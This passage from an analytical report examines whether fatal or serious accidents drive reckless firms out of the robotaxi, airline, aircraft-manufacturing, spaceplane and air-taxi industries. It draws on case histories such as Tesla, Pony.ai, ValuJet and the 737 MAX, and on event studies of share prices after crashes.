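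California's order is compatible with Waymo's good safety record because the DMV stopped a kind of driving that the record doesn't measure. But treating a suspension as proof of recklessness would have ranked Waymo, which has the strongest published safety evidence, among the most reckless firms.

### Tesla after the Autopilot deaths

Tesla sells driver-assistance software under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD). Both steer and brake, but the driver must keep watching the road. The first known American death involving Autopilot was in May 2016, when a Tesla drove under a truck that was crossing a Florida highway.

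There is good evidence that Tesla took risks its competitors avoided. In 2017 the NTSB asked Tesla and five other carmakers to limit driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to check more effectively that drivers were paying attention. By early 2020, Tesla was the only one that had not formally replied. GM's Super Cruise, which went on sale in 2017, worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver's eyes. Tesla left Autopilot available on ordinary roads, and in March 2019 another of its cars drove under a crossing truck in Florida.

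A month later, George McGee was using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

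More than seven years after the crash, the case is still on appeal. In July 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief urging the appeals court to throw out the verdict. Florida's attorney general asked it to do the same or at least reduce the punitive damages, as Electrek reported in *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Even if Tesla loses, $243 million is about 0.25% of its yearly revenue.

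Tesla's sales did not visibly suffer from the Autopilot deaths. The company delivered about 76,000 cars in 2016 and 1.8 million in 2023. Deliveries fell to about 1.6 million in 2025, but analysts mostly blamed competition, aging models and the politics of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The decline shows that Tesla's buyers will switch to other brands, so a lack of alternatives probably doesn't explain why they kept buying after the deaths.

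The public may not have known about many of the crashes. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026. Four were fatal, and the public had never connected them to Autopilot or FSD. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) described federal records with so much blacked out that it is unclear what the public can learn from them. A rising count doesn't prove that the software is getting worse, since more people are using it, and a system can be switched on during a crash without causing it. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), writing on a blog critical of Tesla, calculates that crashes have grown faster than miles driven, but also notes that more of those miles are now in cities, where driving is harder.

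Tesla's robotaxis, which began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, are equally difficult to judge. By mid-March 2026 the company had reported 15 crashes in about 800,000 miles, according to *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay*, an article in the transport newsletter Changing Lanes. That is one per 53,000 miles, more than four times the rate of minor collisions that Tesla gives for human drivers. Part of the gap may exist because companies are more likely than ordinary drivers to report every crash that qualifies, according to IIHS. But a 2025 change to the federal rules brought the damage threshold for companies closer to the one for human drivers, so reporting explains less of the gap than it once would have. Nobody outside Tesla can check how serious the 15 crashes were, because the company blacks out its descriptions of them.

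The later figures have the same weakness. Tesla said in July that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles unsupervised without a "notable" incident (Compton, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*, 2026), but the company decides what is notable. Its new two-seat Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, 2026). The crashes were probably less serious than they sound, because four happened in driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two that injured people happened during tests with a driver on board, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*.

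Tesla has kept growing despite all this. In early December 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million miles, but did not specify how many of those miles were unsupervised. It was expanding into suburbs of Austin and planned to start Cybercab rides in Miami on December 10, according to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*. Tesla is the clearest case in this industry of a firm that took avoidable risks, had fatal accidents and stayed in the market.

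### Pony.ai and TuSimple

Pony.ai, a robotaxi developer operating in California and China, lost its California permits but still prospered. In October 2021 one of its driverless test cars hit a road divider and a sign in Fremont. Nobody was hurt, but the DMV suspended its driverless permit three weeks later. In May 2022 the DMV also revoked its permit to test with safety drivers, because Pony.ai had failed to monitor their driving records. The revocation is better evidence of carelessness than the crash, since it concerned how the company ran its tests.

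Investors still valued Pony.ai at $8.5 billion in March 2022, between the two orders. Its value had fallen to about $4.5 billion when it listed its shares in New York in November 2024, but by then investors had lost enthusiasm for the whole industry. A second listing in Hong Kong a year later raised over $800 million, and by the end of 2025 Pony.ai had more than 1,000 robotaxis, mostly in large Chinese cities. California could bar the company only from its own roads, and Pony.ai was growing fastest in China.

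TuSimple, which developed driverless trucks in San Diego, announced in December 2023 that it was closing its US business. The announcement came twenty months after a crash, though the crash may not have been the cause. In April 2022, one of its trucks swerved across an Arizona highway into a concrete barrier with two employees aboard. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the truck had carried out a steering command about two and a half minutes old, which the software should have discarded. Former employees told the newspaper that the company was taking risks to get trucks to market quickly. TuSimple blamed human error.

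In October 2022 the board fired TuSimple's chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, over the company's dealings with Hydron, a truck start-up with Chinese backing. Federal agencies were investigating whether TuSimple had improperly shared technology with Hydron. The truck maker Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple that December, and several rounds of layoffs followed. The crash may have made partners and investors more nervous, but the Hydron affair and the shortage of money would probably have driven TuSimple out of the market anyway. TuSimple later moved into animation and video games, and Hou founded another driverless truck company, Bot Auto, in Houston.

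TuSimple had listed its shares a year before the crash. In *The effect of AV company business models on safety* (2022), the safety engineer Philip Koopman warned that a plan to list or sell a company can work against safety. Buyers reward visible progress, such as removing the safety driver, and the founders can leave the safety work to the next owner. He added that venture capital often comes with a five-year timetable, which is too short to develop and widely deploy a self-driving car. Klein and Leffler's condition for honest behavior fails here because an owner who expects to sell soon has little stake in the firm's later profits.

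### Closures without an accident

Argo AI, a Pittsburgh company funded by Ford and Volkswagen, had about 2,000 employees when it closed in October 2022. It had no accident comparable to Uber's or Cruise's. Ford, which wrote off $2.7 billion, said that profitable self-driving cars at scale were still a long way off and that it preferred to spend the money on driver assistance, which it could sell sooner. Argo had also failed to attract new investors.

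GM gave almost the same reasons as Ford when it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis two years later. Ford withdrew without an accident, which makes it more plausible that GM would eventually have withdrawn without one too.

Starsky Robotics, a driverless truck start-up, closed in 2020, less than a year after it sent a truck down a Florida highway with nobody on board. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote afterward that the company had put much of its effort into safety, but that investors gave it little credit because new features impressed them more. His company's failure gives him an obvious reason to say this, but his account fits Koopman's. If they are right, careful firms may be at least as likely as reckless ones to close for lack of money.

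These closures were part of a wider retreat. The number of companies with a California permit to test self-driving cars with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36, according to a California State Assembly document. At least 22 companies, or 38 percent of those at the peak, have therefore given up or lost that permit. Some may have merged or moved their tests elsewhere rather than left the industry.

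Few of the self-driving firms that closed can have done so because of a crash. IIHS found 159 crashes nationwide from 2021 to 2024 that were serious enough to report to the police and happened while the automation was driving. Waymo had 89 of these, Cruise 50, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox 10, and all other companies together 10. A firm that closes after an accident may therefore have been about to close anyway.

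### Learning from other firms' accidents

Reckless firms that survive an accident may not become more careful. In the 2026 essay *A Crash Course for Robotaxis*, Bauranov, a former aviation safety researcher, argues that self-driving companies keep repeating one another's accidents. Eight months after the Cruise collision, a Waymo hit a metal barrier while turning. The barrier caught on the car, which pushed it along the side of five parked vehicles while trying to pull over. Like the Cruise car, the Waymo moved after an impact when it should have stopped. Bauranov also searched federal records and found other robotaxis that kept going after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. Passengers have also repeatedly opened doors into traffic.

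He gives examples but no accident rates, which limits what the examples can prove. Waymo's mileage is growing so fast that the same kind of accident could happen more often each year even as each mile became safer. Most of his examples also involve Waymo, because it carries nearly all the passengers.

Firmer evidence shows that a company can fail to learn from its own mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations had come after it, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's problem with freeway closures followed the same pattern. Waymo has strong reasons to fix both problems, so the obstacle is more likely technical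 than a lack of concern.

Bauranov blames the lack of a system for sharing lessons from accidents. NHTSA can make a company recall a faulty design, but he argues that it also needs the power to make every other company test for the same dangerous behavior, as aviation regulators can. The agency lost a quarter of its staff in 2025. Competition doesn't encourage companies to share lessons either, because a company that gains from a rival's accident, as Waymo did from Cruise's, has little reason to help prevent the next one.

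### Accepting liability as a sign of safety

Outsiders cannot easily inspect self-driving software, so Changing Lanes proposes the simpler test of whether a company agrees to pay for the harm its software causes. A company confident in its cars should agree because it expects to pay little, while one that knows its cars are dangerous should refuse. If this is right, regulators could identify reckless firms before an accident.

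The argument depends on the company being able to pay. Suppose accepting liability wins a company business worth $10 million a year, and a serious crash would cost $100 million. A careful company with a 2 percent chance of such a crash each year expects to pay $2 million, so it accepts. A reckless one with a 20 percent chance expects to pay $20 million, so it refuses. But if the reckless company has only $5 million in assets and insurance, it can lose no more than that, so its expected cost drops to $1 million and it accepts too. The test therefore works worst for start-ups that couldn't pay a large judgment, and regulators usually know least about those companies. The $5 million in this example is the amount California has long required companies to be able to pay before they test on its roads.

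Waymo fits the argument well. It accepts responsibility for its software's driving in every market, including cities where Uber manages the cars, and it has the best safety record. But it may accept responsibility partly because its parent company, Alphabet, is rich enough to make that commitment credible and affordable.

Tesla may fit too, but too little is public about its robotaxis to compare them fairly with Waymo's. Tesla has not disclosed how it insures them, for example. Tesla's manual makes the driver responsible even when FSD is on, and its purchase agreement sends customers' claims to private arbitration. But Ford and GM also hold the driver responsible when their driver-assistance systems are on, so refusing liability for this kind of product doesn't set Tesla apart.

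Other companies fit the pattern less well. In 2022 journalists reported that Mercedes-Benz would accept legal responsibility while its Drive Pilot system was driving. Koopman pointed out the following year that the company had promised only what product law already required, and its subscription terms limited even that. Changing Lanes admits to having believed the original reports, which makes it doubtful that anyone can interpret this signal at a glance. Cruise accepted fault and reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car had dragged, but it also misled regulators about what had happened to her. Pony.ai, TuSimple and Argo are weak evidence either way, because they mostly ran their own test vehicles and would have struggled to blame a customer.

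The newsletter Changing Lanes proposes making full liability a condition of every permit. Critics of strict liability for manufacturers have argued that small companies might be unable to buy insurance, which would protect the largest firms from competition. Changing Lanes replies that insurers can price a liability defined in advance more easily than the risk of a $243 million verdict. That is plausible, but the condition would keep out reckless start-ups only if it also required enough insurance to cover a serious crash and insurers could tell which applicants were dangerous.

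## Airlines after fatal crashes

Self-driving companies have had so few serious accidents that interpreting each one depends on judging a single company's motives. Airlines provide much more data. Dozens of fatal crashes since the early 1960s have involved publicly traded US carriers, and economists can combine the carriers' share prices with traffic figures and official findings on the causes. Airline passengers also risk their own lives, so if customers can drive reckless firms out of any market, they should be able to do it in this one.

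### Measuring the cost of a crash

Most of the research uses event studies, which estimate what an event cost a firm from the movement of its share price. A share price reflects the profits investors expect, so a sudden fall shows how far they have lowered their expectations. Economists first work out, from ordinary days before the crash, how the airline's shares usually move with the market. They then subtract the usual movement from the actual one:

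abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the shares respond to the market, and a is their average drift. Suppose an airline worth $1 billion has a b of 1.2 and no drift. On the first trading day after a crash, the market falls by 0.5 percent, so the airline's shares should fall by 0.6 percent. If they fall by 2.1 percent instead, the abnormal return is −1.5 percent, which means the crash cost shareholders about $15 million.

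A fall in an airline's share price after a single crash is weak evidence that the crash caused it, because share prices move for many reasons. If the airline's abnormal returns typically vary by 2 percentage points a day, a fall of 1.5 percent is unremarkable. Over 62 similar crashes, though, the noise in the average shrinks to about 0.25 points (2 divided by the square root of 62), so chance would be a poor explanation for an average fall of 1.5 percent.

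Investors can also overreact. In *Sentiment and stock prices*, Kaplanski and Levy (2010) found that the whole stock market lost more than $60 billion on average after an aviation disaster, although the real economic loss was no more than $1 billion. Prices reversed within two days. Subtracting the market's movement in an event study removes much of this overreaction, but not all of it, since small and risky shares fell the most. In *Market forces and airline safety*, Scheraga and Ornstein attribute the large price movements after accidents to short-term trading in airline shares, and conclude that these movements give airlines no direct motive to improve safety.

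### Investors, passengers and rivals

*Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (Borenstein and Zimmerman, 1988) studied 74 fatal accidents between 1962 and 1985. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose, 1991), a review of this research, reports that in the 62 accidents with passengers on board, the airline's shares lost an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days. That was about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Borenstein and Zimmerman considered the loss quite small compared with the total cost to society. Even at a modest $2 million per life, a crash that kills 50 people costs society $100 million, roughly eight times what the shareholders lost.

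Insurance pays for most of the direct damage, including the aircraft and the victims' claims. The fall in the airline's share price should therefore mostly reflect the later effects investors expect, such as higher premiums or fewer passengers.

Borenstein and Zimmerman compared each airline's traffic after a crash with the traffic they would have expected without it. They found little or no effect for crashes before deregulation in 1978. After 13 later crashes, airlines lost traffic equal to 10 to 15 percent of one month's volume, mostly in the first two months. This estimate is statistically weak and hard to reconcile with the share prices. It implies an average revenue loss of over $100 million, far more than the fall in market value, and shares did not fall further at the airlines that lost more revenue.

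Savage points out in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* that airlines may have hidden part of the damage by cutting fares after a crash. He also cites a study of Taiwan between 1981 and 1999 that found a stronger response, with airlines losing about 22 percent of their monthly traffic for two and a half months on average. Even that loss totals just over half a month's passengers, which a solvent airline should be able to survive.

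Investors may judge fault better than these averages suggest. Mitchell and Maloney (1989), whose results Rose summarizes, divided 56 crashes between 1964 and 1987 into 34 that involved pilot error and 22 in which the airline was not at fault. After the pilot-error crashes, the airlines' shares fell by 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the others, the estimated fall was about half as large and too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors do not punish blameless airlines. Rose was less sure because the groups are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

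Customers may react weakly to a crash for two opposite reasons. They may be unable to tell which airlines are dangerous, or they may already believe, correctly, that the airline is about as safe as its rivals, in which case one crash is bad luck and gives them no reason to change their minds. Rose argues that customers might punish a truly careless airline so severely that no airline dares to become one, and an event study would still find almost no reaction to crashes. The studies are therefore consistent with deterrence. But they do not show that customers drive airlines out of the market after crashes, which selection for safety requires.

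Crashes can also hurt competitors. Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998), in *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, examined the shares of airlines that had not crashed. They measured how much each one's routes overlapped with those of the airline that had, and fitted a line of the form

rival's abnormal return = c + d × route overlap

If passengers switch airlines after a crash, close competitors should gain most. If people fly less altogether, even an airline with no overlapping routes should lose. Bosch and colleagues found both effects. In Taiwan, rivals' traffic temporarily fell by about 5 percent. Such a drop in demand would hurt careful airlines most where they do not compete with the careless one.

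### Aircraft makers, from the DC-10 to the 737 MAX

A crash can also cast doubt on the aircraft. Chalk (1987) examined 19 crashes in which aircraft failure was a factor. He found that the manufacturer's shares lost nearly 4 percent, or an average of $21.3 million, over the next five trading days, and argued that market forces accounted for part of the loss. But Rose notes that Chalk found no significant loss for Boeing or Lockheed. The average depends heavily on McDonnell Douglas, particularly on one crash of its DC-10.

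The crash of an American Airlines DC-10 in Chicago in May 1979 killed 273 people. McDonnell Douglas, which made the plane, lost about 10 percent of its market value, roughly $100 million, in the first four days. It lost about another 10 percent when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew its approval of the DC-10 and grounded every one in the United States. American Airlines' shares fell by 2 percent after the crash and 5.3 percent after the grounding. Shares in other airlines with DC-10s fell by 2.9 percent after the grounding, while shares in airlines without them were unaffected. Investors seem to have worried about regulatory action at least as much as about losing passengers.

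Passengers soon went back to the DC-10. A study of 18 routes found no systematic change in the DC-10's share of traffic between the six months before the crash and the six months after. After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three passengers who would normally have booked the aircraft avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings were back to within 10 percent of their earlier level. McDonnell Douglas's shares moved with the market.

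The Boeing 737 MAX is a harder test because two new aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. More than 40 countries had grounded the plane or closed their airspace to it before the FAA acted, according to WHDH's *Boeing takes hit to its reputation after 2 plane crashes*. This time some customers reacted. The Indonesian airline Garuda announced it was canceling its order for 49 of the planes, worth about $5 billion, because prospective passengers were asking about them, as Global Finance reported in *Boeing Crashes Its Growth Model*.

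Boeing stayed in the market after the two 737 MAX crashes. In January 2021 it agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that its employees had misled the FAA about the plane's flight-control software, and most of the money went to airlines and victims' families. The charge is better evidence of recklessness than the crashes, since it concerns what Boeing told its regulator before they happened. But airlines that wanted large passenger jets had only one other major supplier, Airbus, and they could not make it build more planes at will.

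Newer event studies mostly agree that a manufacturer loses value when investors blame its aircraft, but they disagree about its rivals. Witting (2020) found negative reactions to the MAX crashes among both airlines and manufacturers. Cró, Moutinho and Martins (2025), in *Stock Market Reaction to the Recurring Incidents at Boeing*, studied eight nonfatal incidents in the first half of 2024. Boeing's shares fell, while shares in Airbus and the smaller manufacturer Embraer rose. Airlines as a group were unaffected, but those that flew mostly Boeings, had poor safety records or sold cheap tickets lost value. The results for rivals may differ because investors worry about the whole industry after fatal crashes but blame a single company for a run of smaller failures.

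Boeing survived the earlier 737 MAX crashes, but the 2024 incidents also suggest that it had not learned enough from them. Cró and colleagues report that 737 MAX production failed 33 of 89 tests in an FAA audit. They connect the failures to years of cost-cutting and outsourcing, and to pressure to keep up with Airbus. In this case, competition encouraged Boeing to take risks as well as penalizing it for them.

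### Air Florida and ValuJet

The studies of share prices measure how much crashes hurt airlines, but not whether the airlines survive. The Heritage Foundation's two examples of airlines that suffered for being unsafe, Air Florida and ValuJet, both stopped flying under those names after fatal crashes.

Air Florida began as an intrastate airline and grew quickly after deregulation. On January 13, 1982, one of its Boeing 737s took off from Washington in a snowstorm, hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River, killing 78 people. The NTSB blamed the crew, who had left the engines' anti-ice system off, started the takeoff with snow or ice on the wings, and continued it when the instruments looked wrong. It also found that Air Florida had grown so fast that it promoted pilots sooner than was normal in the industry. The comparison with other airlines makes this finding useful evidence of recklessness,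 but investigators made that comparison only after the crash.

The FAA did not ground Air Florida, which flew for almost two and a half more years before filing for bankruptcy in July 1984. Apart from the crash, it was hurt by having expanded rapidly just before a recession, fare wars and the flight restrictions that followed the air traffic controllers' strike of August 1981. Braniff, a larger airline that had also expanded rapidly after deregulation, collapsed in May 1982 even though it had gone more than a decade without a major crash. Continental filed for bankruptcy in 1983. The Washington crash must have hurt Air Florida, but the effects that Borenstein and Zimmerman measured would have faded long before 1984, and the airline could easily have failed without the crash.

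ValuJet started flying from Atlanta in October 1993 with old, cheap aircraft and hired contractors to maintain them. It made a profit of about $21 million in 1994, its first full year, and more than $60 million in 1995.

Warnings about ValuJet's safety also came before its crash. In August 1995, the US Defense Department refused to let it carry military personnel because its quality controls were deficient. In February 1996, FAA staff suggested in an internal memo that the agency consider making the airline requalify for its operating certificate, but the FAA let ValuJet keep flying.

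On May 11, 1996, a fire broke out in the cargo hold of a ValuJet plane, which crashed in the Florida Everglades and killed all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed oxygen generators without the required safety caps. The NTSB blamed SabreTech, ValuJet for supervising it poorly, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that kind of hold. ValuJet stopped flying on June 17 under an agreement with the FAA.

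ValuJet went back into service on September 30 with a much smaller operation. In 1997 its parent company bought the owner of AirTran, a smaller Florida airline, and took the AirTran name. *Public and Private Safety Enforcement in the Air Transportation Industry* (Funari, 2011) lists ValuJet among the airlines that left the market and gives a merger as the reason, but the business continued as AirTran until Southwest bought it in 2011. Its managers would have been unlikely to give up the ValuJet name if passengers had forgotten the crash, so customers probably did punish the brand. But ValuJet escaped its reputation by changing its name, which Klein and Leffler's model rules out.

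ValuJet's survival was not necessarily bad for safety. After the FAA ordered it to stop flying, the airline returned under closer supervision and soon had new management. It later became AirTran, which never had a fatal crash. This looks more like a firm learning from an accident than the market driving out a reckless firm.

### Financial trouble before the crash

When an airline crashes and then closes, existing trouble may have caused both. Some of the models Moses and Savage described predict that firms near failure cut safety. If they do, these firms will have more accidents and will also be more likely to close, whether or not anyone punishes them for the accidents.

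Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested the first part of this story with data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She modeled each airline's expected accidents as

accidents = departures × exp(−0.97 × last year's operating margin + other factors)

The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs. The model also includes factors such as the year, average flight length and the share of flights abroad. In this model, a margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, goes with about 7 percent fewer accidents the next year. At early-1980s rates, that would be a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

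Two features of Rose's study support the view that lower profits cause more accidents. She used the previous year's profits, which the cost of this year's accidents could not have reduced. She also compared each airline's better years with its worse ones, and the effect became larger and clearer. That counts against the idea that some airlines simply have bad managers who both lose money and neglect safety.

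The link between lower profit margins and more accidents seems to come mainly from smaller airlines. Among them, a drop of 10 percentage points in margin was associated with roughly 20 to 30 percent more accidents, while the largest carriers showed no clear change. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to borrow when money is short, or that the FAA may watch them more closely. A later study of US carriers between 1980 and 2002, which Savage reviews, also found the effect at regional airlines but not at major ones.

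Other evidence is mixed. A study of 120 Canadian airlines found that more profitable small carriers had more accidents, although airlines whose debts exceeded their assets had worse records. Another study found that accident rates were highest at airlines close to their profit targets and lower at those far above or below. Managers who can just reach a target by saving money may be more tempted to cut corners than managers who have already missed it.

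Stamolampros (2022, *Economic Pressures on Airlines' Safety Performance*) studied the problem using fuel prices, which have the advantage that a crash at one airline cannot affect them. In monthly US data from 1990 to 2014, a 10 percent rise in fuel prices was followed three months later by an 8 to 9 percent increase in accidents and serious incidents, or about one more every two months at the usual rate. Workplace safety violations at airlines also rose with fuel prices, which suggests that managers were saving money on safety. However, the link between fuel prices and accidents and incidents appears only with a delay of exactly three months, so it needs confirmation.

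Funari followed 98 US passenger airlines from 1990 to 2006 to test whether accidents made them more likely to leave the market. Of these, 49 left before the end of the period, and 34 of those went bankrupt. An average airline had a 1.8 percent chance of leaving in any quarter. One more accident or incident in the previous year raised that chance by up to 3 percentage points, although the evidence was borderline. The number of people injured made almost no difference. If airlines were leaving because they were punished for serious crashes, injuries should have mattered a great deal, because one bad crash can injure hundreds of people while many incidents injure nobody. The pattern fits airlines that were becoming less reliable as they ran out of money.

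Many young airlines also closed without a fatal crash. Of the 19 jet airlines Rose describes that entered after deregulation, most had gone out of business by 1991. Only three had passenger deaths on domestic flights between 1979 and 1986, each in a single crash. The risk of death per flight was about 13 times as high for passengers on the new airlines as on established ones, although this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few crashes. If the new airlines were more dangerous, their failures may have made flying safer on average, but they failed mostly because they could not make money rather than because they had hurt people.

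Financial trouble cannot explain every case. ValuJet was making record profits when inspectors became worried about it. Its problem was closer to that of Air Florida, which the NTSB found had grown faster than it could train and supervise people.

### What regulators, insurers and investigators did

Savage argues that passengers can recognize a notoriously bad airline but have little idea how ordinary airlines compare. Figures on engine shutdowns or pilot errors are hard to get and interpret, and even professionals find it hard to predict how a change in training will affect the accident rate.

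The FAA can see more than an airline's customers can, and it can put the airline out of business without waiting for them to leave. It did this to six of the 98 airlines Funari studied. Three of the six lost their certificates in 1996, when the ValuJet crash had drawn attention to safety at start-up airlines. This is the clearest example in the airline evidence of firms being selected for safety, and it came from a regulator's inspections after another company's crash.

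The FAA's everyday penalties were far weaker. The average fine was about $25,000, more than half were under $10,000, and Funari found no sign that they reduced accidents or injuries. The largest fine, $9.5 million, went to Eastern Airlines shortly before it closed. Funari says it contributed to Eastern's bankruptcy, but Eastern had already been under bankruptcy protection since 1989, after a strike. The FAA also did not always ground aircraft in time, as the ValuJet memo and the late grounding of the 737 MAX show.

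Rules for the whole industry may have saved more lives than closures did. In 1978 the FAA tightened its requirements for pilots, training and maintenance at commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes. Their passenger death rate in 1979–85 was less than half the 1970–78 rate. Rose reports that most of the improvement came from fewer accidents due to equipment failure, pilot error and weather, the kinds of accidents the new rules should have reduced.

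Insurers raised premiums modestly after a crash. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline at fault paid roughly 18 percent more a year for liability insurance over the next five years, a total of about 90 percent of one year's premium. Together with the higher cost of insuring its aircraft, this came to about $10 million, or between a third and a half of the fall in the airline's market value. US airlines must carry insurance to fly, but these studies show only higher prices, not refusals of cover.

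Lawsuits may have helped too. Funari found that ten more lawsuits against an airline in one quarter were associated with about one fewer injury in the next. But a bad crash brings many lawsuits, and another bad crash is unlikely within three months whatever the airline does. Injuries would therefore tend to fall afterward even if the lawsuits had no effect.

Accident investigators can also correct investors' first guess about who was to blame. McDonnell Douglas's shares fell after the 1979 Chicago crash, then recovered at least part of their losses when evidence emerged that improper maintenance was the likely cause. The NTSB's findings on the ValuJet fire led to changes at airlines that had done nothing to attract attention. In 1998 the FAA ordered them to install smoke detectors and fire suppression in the same kind of cargo hold, which the NTSB had recommended years before the crash.

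## Makers of air taxis, spaceplanes, submersibles and delivery drones

Most of these companies survived their accidents, even though a serious accident should be far more dangerous to them than fatal crashes have been to established airlines. An airline that loses one aircraft can keep flying the others, while a young company with one product and a prototype or two may have nothing left to fly and usually has no revenue. Several rivals closed without having a comparable accident.

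### Virgin Galactic after a fatal test flight

Virgin Galactic sells short trips to the edge of space in a rocket plane that a larger aircraft carries up and releases. On October 31, 2014, its first SpaceShipTwo broke apart over the Mojave Desert during a test flight. The copilot, Michael Alsbury, died, and the pilot was badly injured. Scaled Composites, a subsidiary of the defense company Northrop Grumman, had designed the craft and was running the tests.

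SpaceShipTwo slows its descent with a mechanism called the feather, which swings its tail upward. The crew was supposed to unlock the feather at 1.4 times the speed of sound, but Alsbury unlocked it at about 0.8 times. At that speed, the forces on the tail were strong enough to push it up, and the craft broke apart within seconds. The NTSB said the probable cause was Scaled's failure to consider that a single human error could destroy the vehicle. The developers had worried mostly about pilots unlocking the feather too late and had not made sure that the pilots understood the danger of unlocking it too early, according to Air & Space Magazine's *SpaceShipTwo Crash Was Due to Pilot Error*.

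Some evidence of carelessness predates the accident. A 2010 Scaled email and a 2011 presentation mentioned the danger of early unlocking, but the investigators found little sign that anyone had raised it with the pilots since. The FAA had also noticed that Scaled's safety analysis did not deal properly with human error, but in 2013 it waived the requirement to analyze it, without a request from Scaled. SpaceNews reported that the NTSB criticized the FAA's space office for rushing to approve the experimental permit.

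Scaled lost its role in the tests but continued to build experimental aircraft. Virgin Galactic took over the testing and added a device to stop crews from unlocking the feather too soon. About 700 people had reserved seats before the crash, at up to $250,000 each, and only a few percent asked for refunds. The company's founder, Richard Branson, kept funding it through his Virgin Group. Virgin Galactic first flew paying customers on June 29, 2023, more than eight and a half years after the accident. It made seven commercial flights, then retired its only working spaceship in June 2024 to focus on building new ones.

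Virgin Galactic reported "substantial doubt" in its latest quarterly filing that it can stay in business for another 12 months, according to Jspace News' *Virgin Galactic moves first commercial flight to early Q2 2027* (2026). It had $184 million at the end of September 2026 and expected to use $80 million to $90 million of that by the end of the year. It has arranged to sell up to $250 million in new shares, but at least 35 percent of the proceeds must go toward repaying debt. The first of its new spaceships, Apeiron, flew beneath its carrier aircraft in late October, according to Wall's *Watch Virgin Galactic's new 'Delta-class' space plane take to the skies* (2026). The company hopes to carry passengers in it in spring 2027.

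If Virgin Galactic fails, it will be because it has spent years building spaceships with almost no income, not because it lacks demand. More than 700 people still hold reservations, and its newest seats cost $850,000. But people who want to ride a rocket may be unusually tolerant of risk, so their loyalty is weak evidence of how ordinary passengers would react to an accident.

### Air taxis that crashed and air taxis that ran out of money

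Several companies are developing electric air taxis, which take off vertically like a helicopter and then fly on wings. Joby, in California, lost one of its two prototypes on February 16, 2022, when a propeller blade came off while pilots on the ground were flying it faster than it would ever fly in service. Vertical Aerospace, in Britain, lost a prototype on August 9, 2023, when a propeller blade came off during a test of how the aircraft would fly with a failed motor. Nobody was on board either aircraft, and nobody was hurt.

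These crashes are poor evidence of recklessness, because a careful developer is supposed to find the limits of its aircraft with nobody on board. The survival of Joby and Vertical therefore doesn't count against the claim that accidents remove reckless firms, but it does show that a company with only one product can survive losing a prototype.

Joby had raised over $1 billion by listing its shares six months before its crash. Three months after the crash, the FAA gave it permission to operate as an airline, using conventional aircraft at first. Delta Air Lines invested $60 million that October, and Toyota agreed in 2024 to invest another $500 million. Joby had hoped to carry its first US passengers before the end of 2026, but Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reports that it has postponed this to 2027. The crash does not seem to have put Joby behind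 its rival Archer, which has slipped to the same year and still has to complete a piloted transition from vertical to winged flight. Joby achieved this in 2025. Joby's shares had fallen 56 percent in 2026 by early November, but Moadel (2026), in *Joby Is Still Down 56% in 2026*, links investors' doubts to the growing number of shares and notes that the company still has billions in the bank.

Vertical came much closer to failure. In late 2024, with money running out, it agreed to a rescue in which its main lender, Mudrick Capital, exchanged debt for shares and took control from the founder. *Vertical Aerospace Lines Up $100 Million Financing* (Ryan, 2026) reports that in August 2026 it arranged about $100 million more, $40 million of it from Mudrick. Aviation Week's *Vertical CEO Defends Progress As Financial Pressures Mount* reports that by October its finances were again raising doubts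 about whether it could get its Valo aircraft certified.

The crash may have weakened Vertical's position with lenders by delaying its first piloted flights. But two German air taxi companies ran out of money in the same few months without a comparable crash. Lilium, based near Munich, had raised more than $1 billion. It announced in October 2024 that it would file for insolvency, after a parliamentary committee refused to guarantee half of a €100 million loan. On Christmas Eve, investors agreed to rescue it, but the money did not arrive, and Lilium filed again in February 2025. Archer later bought about 300 of its patents for €18 million. A fire had destroyed a Lilium prototype during maintenance in 2020, but it hurt nobody, and the company went on to raise far more money.

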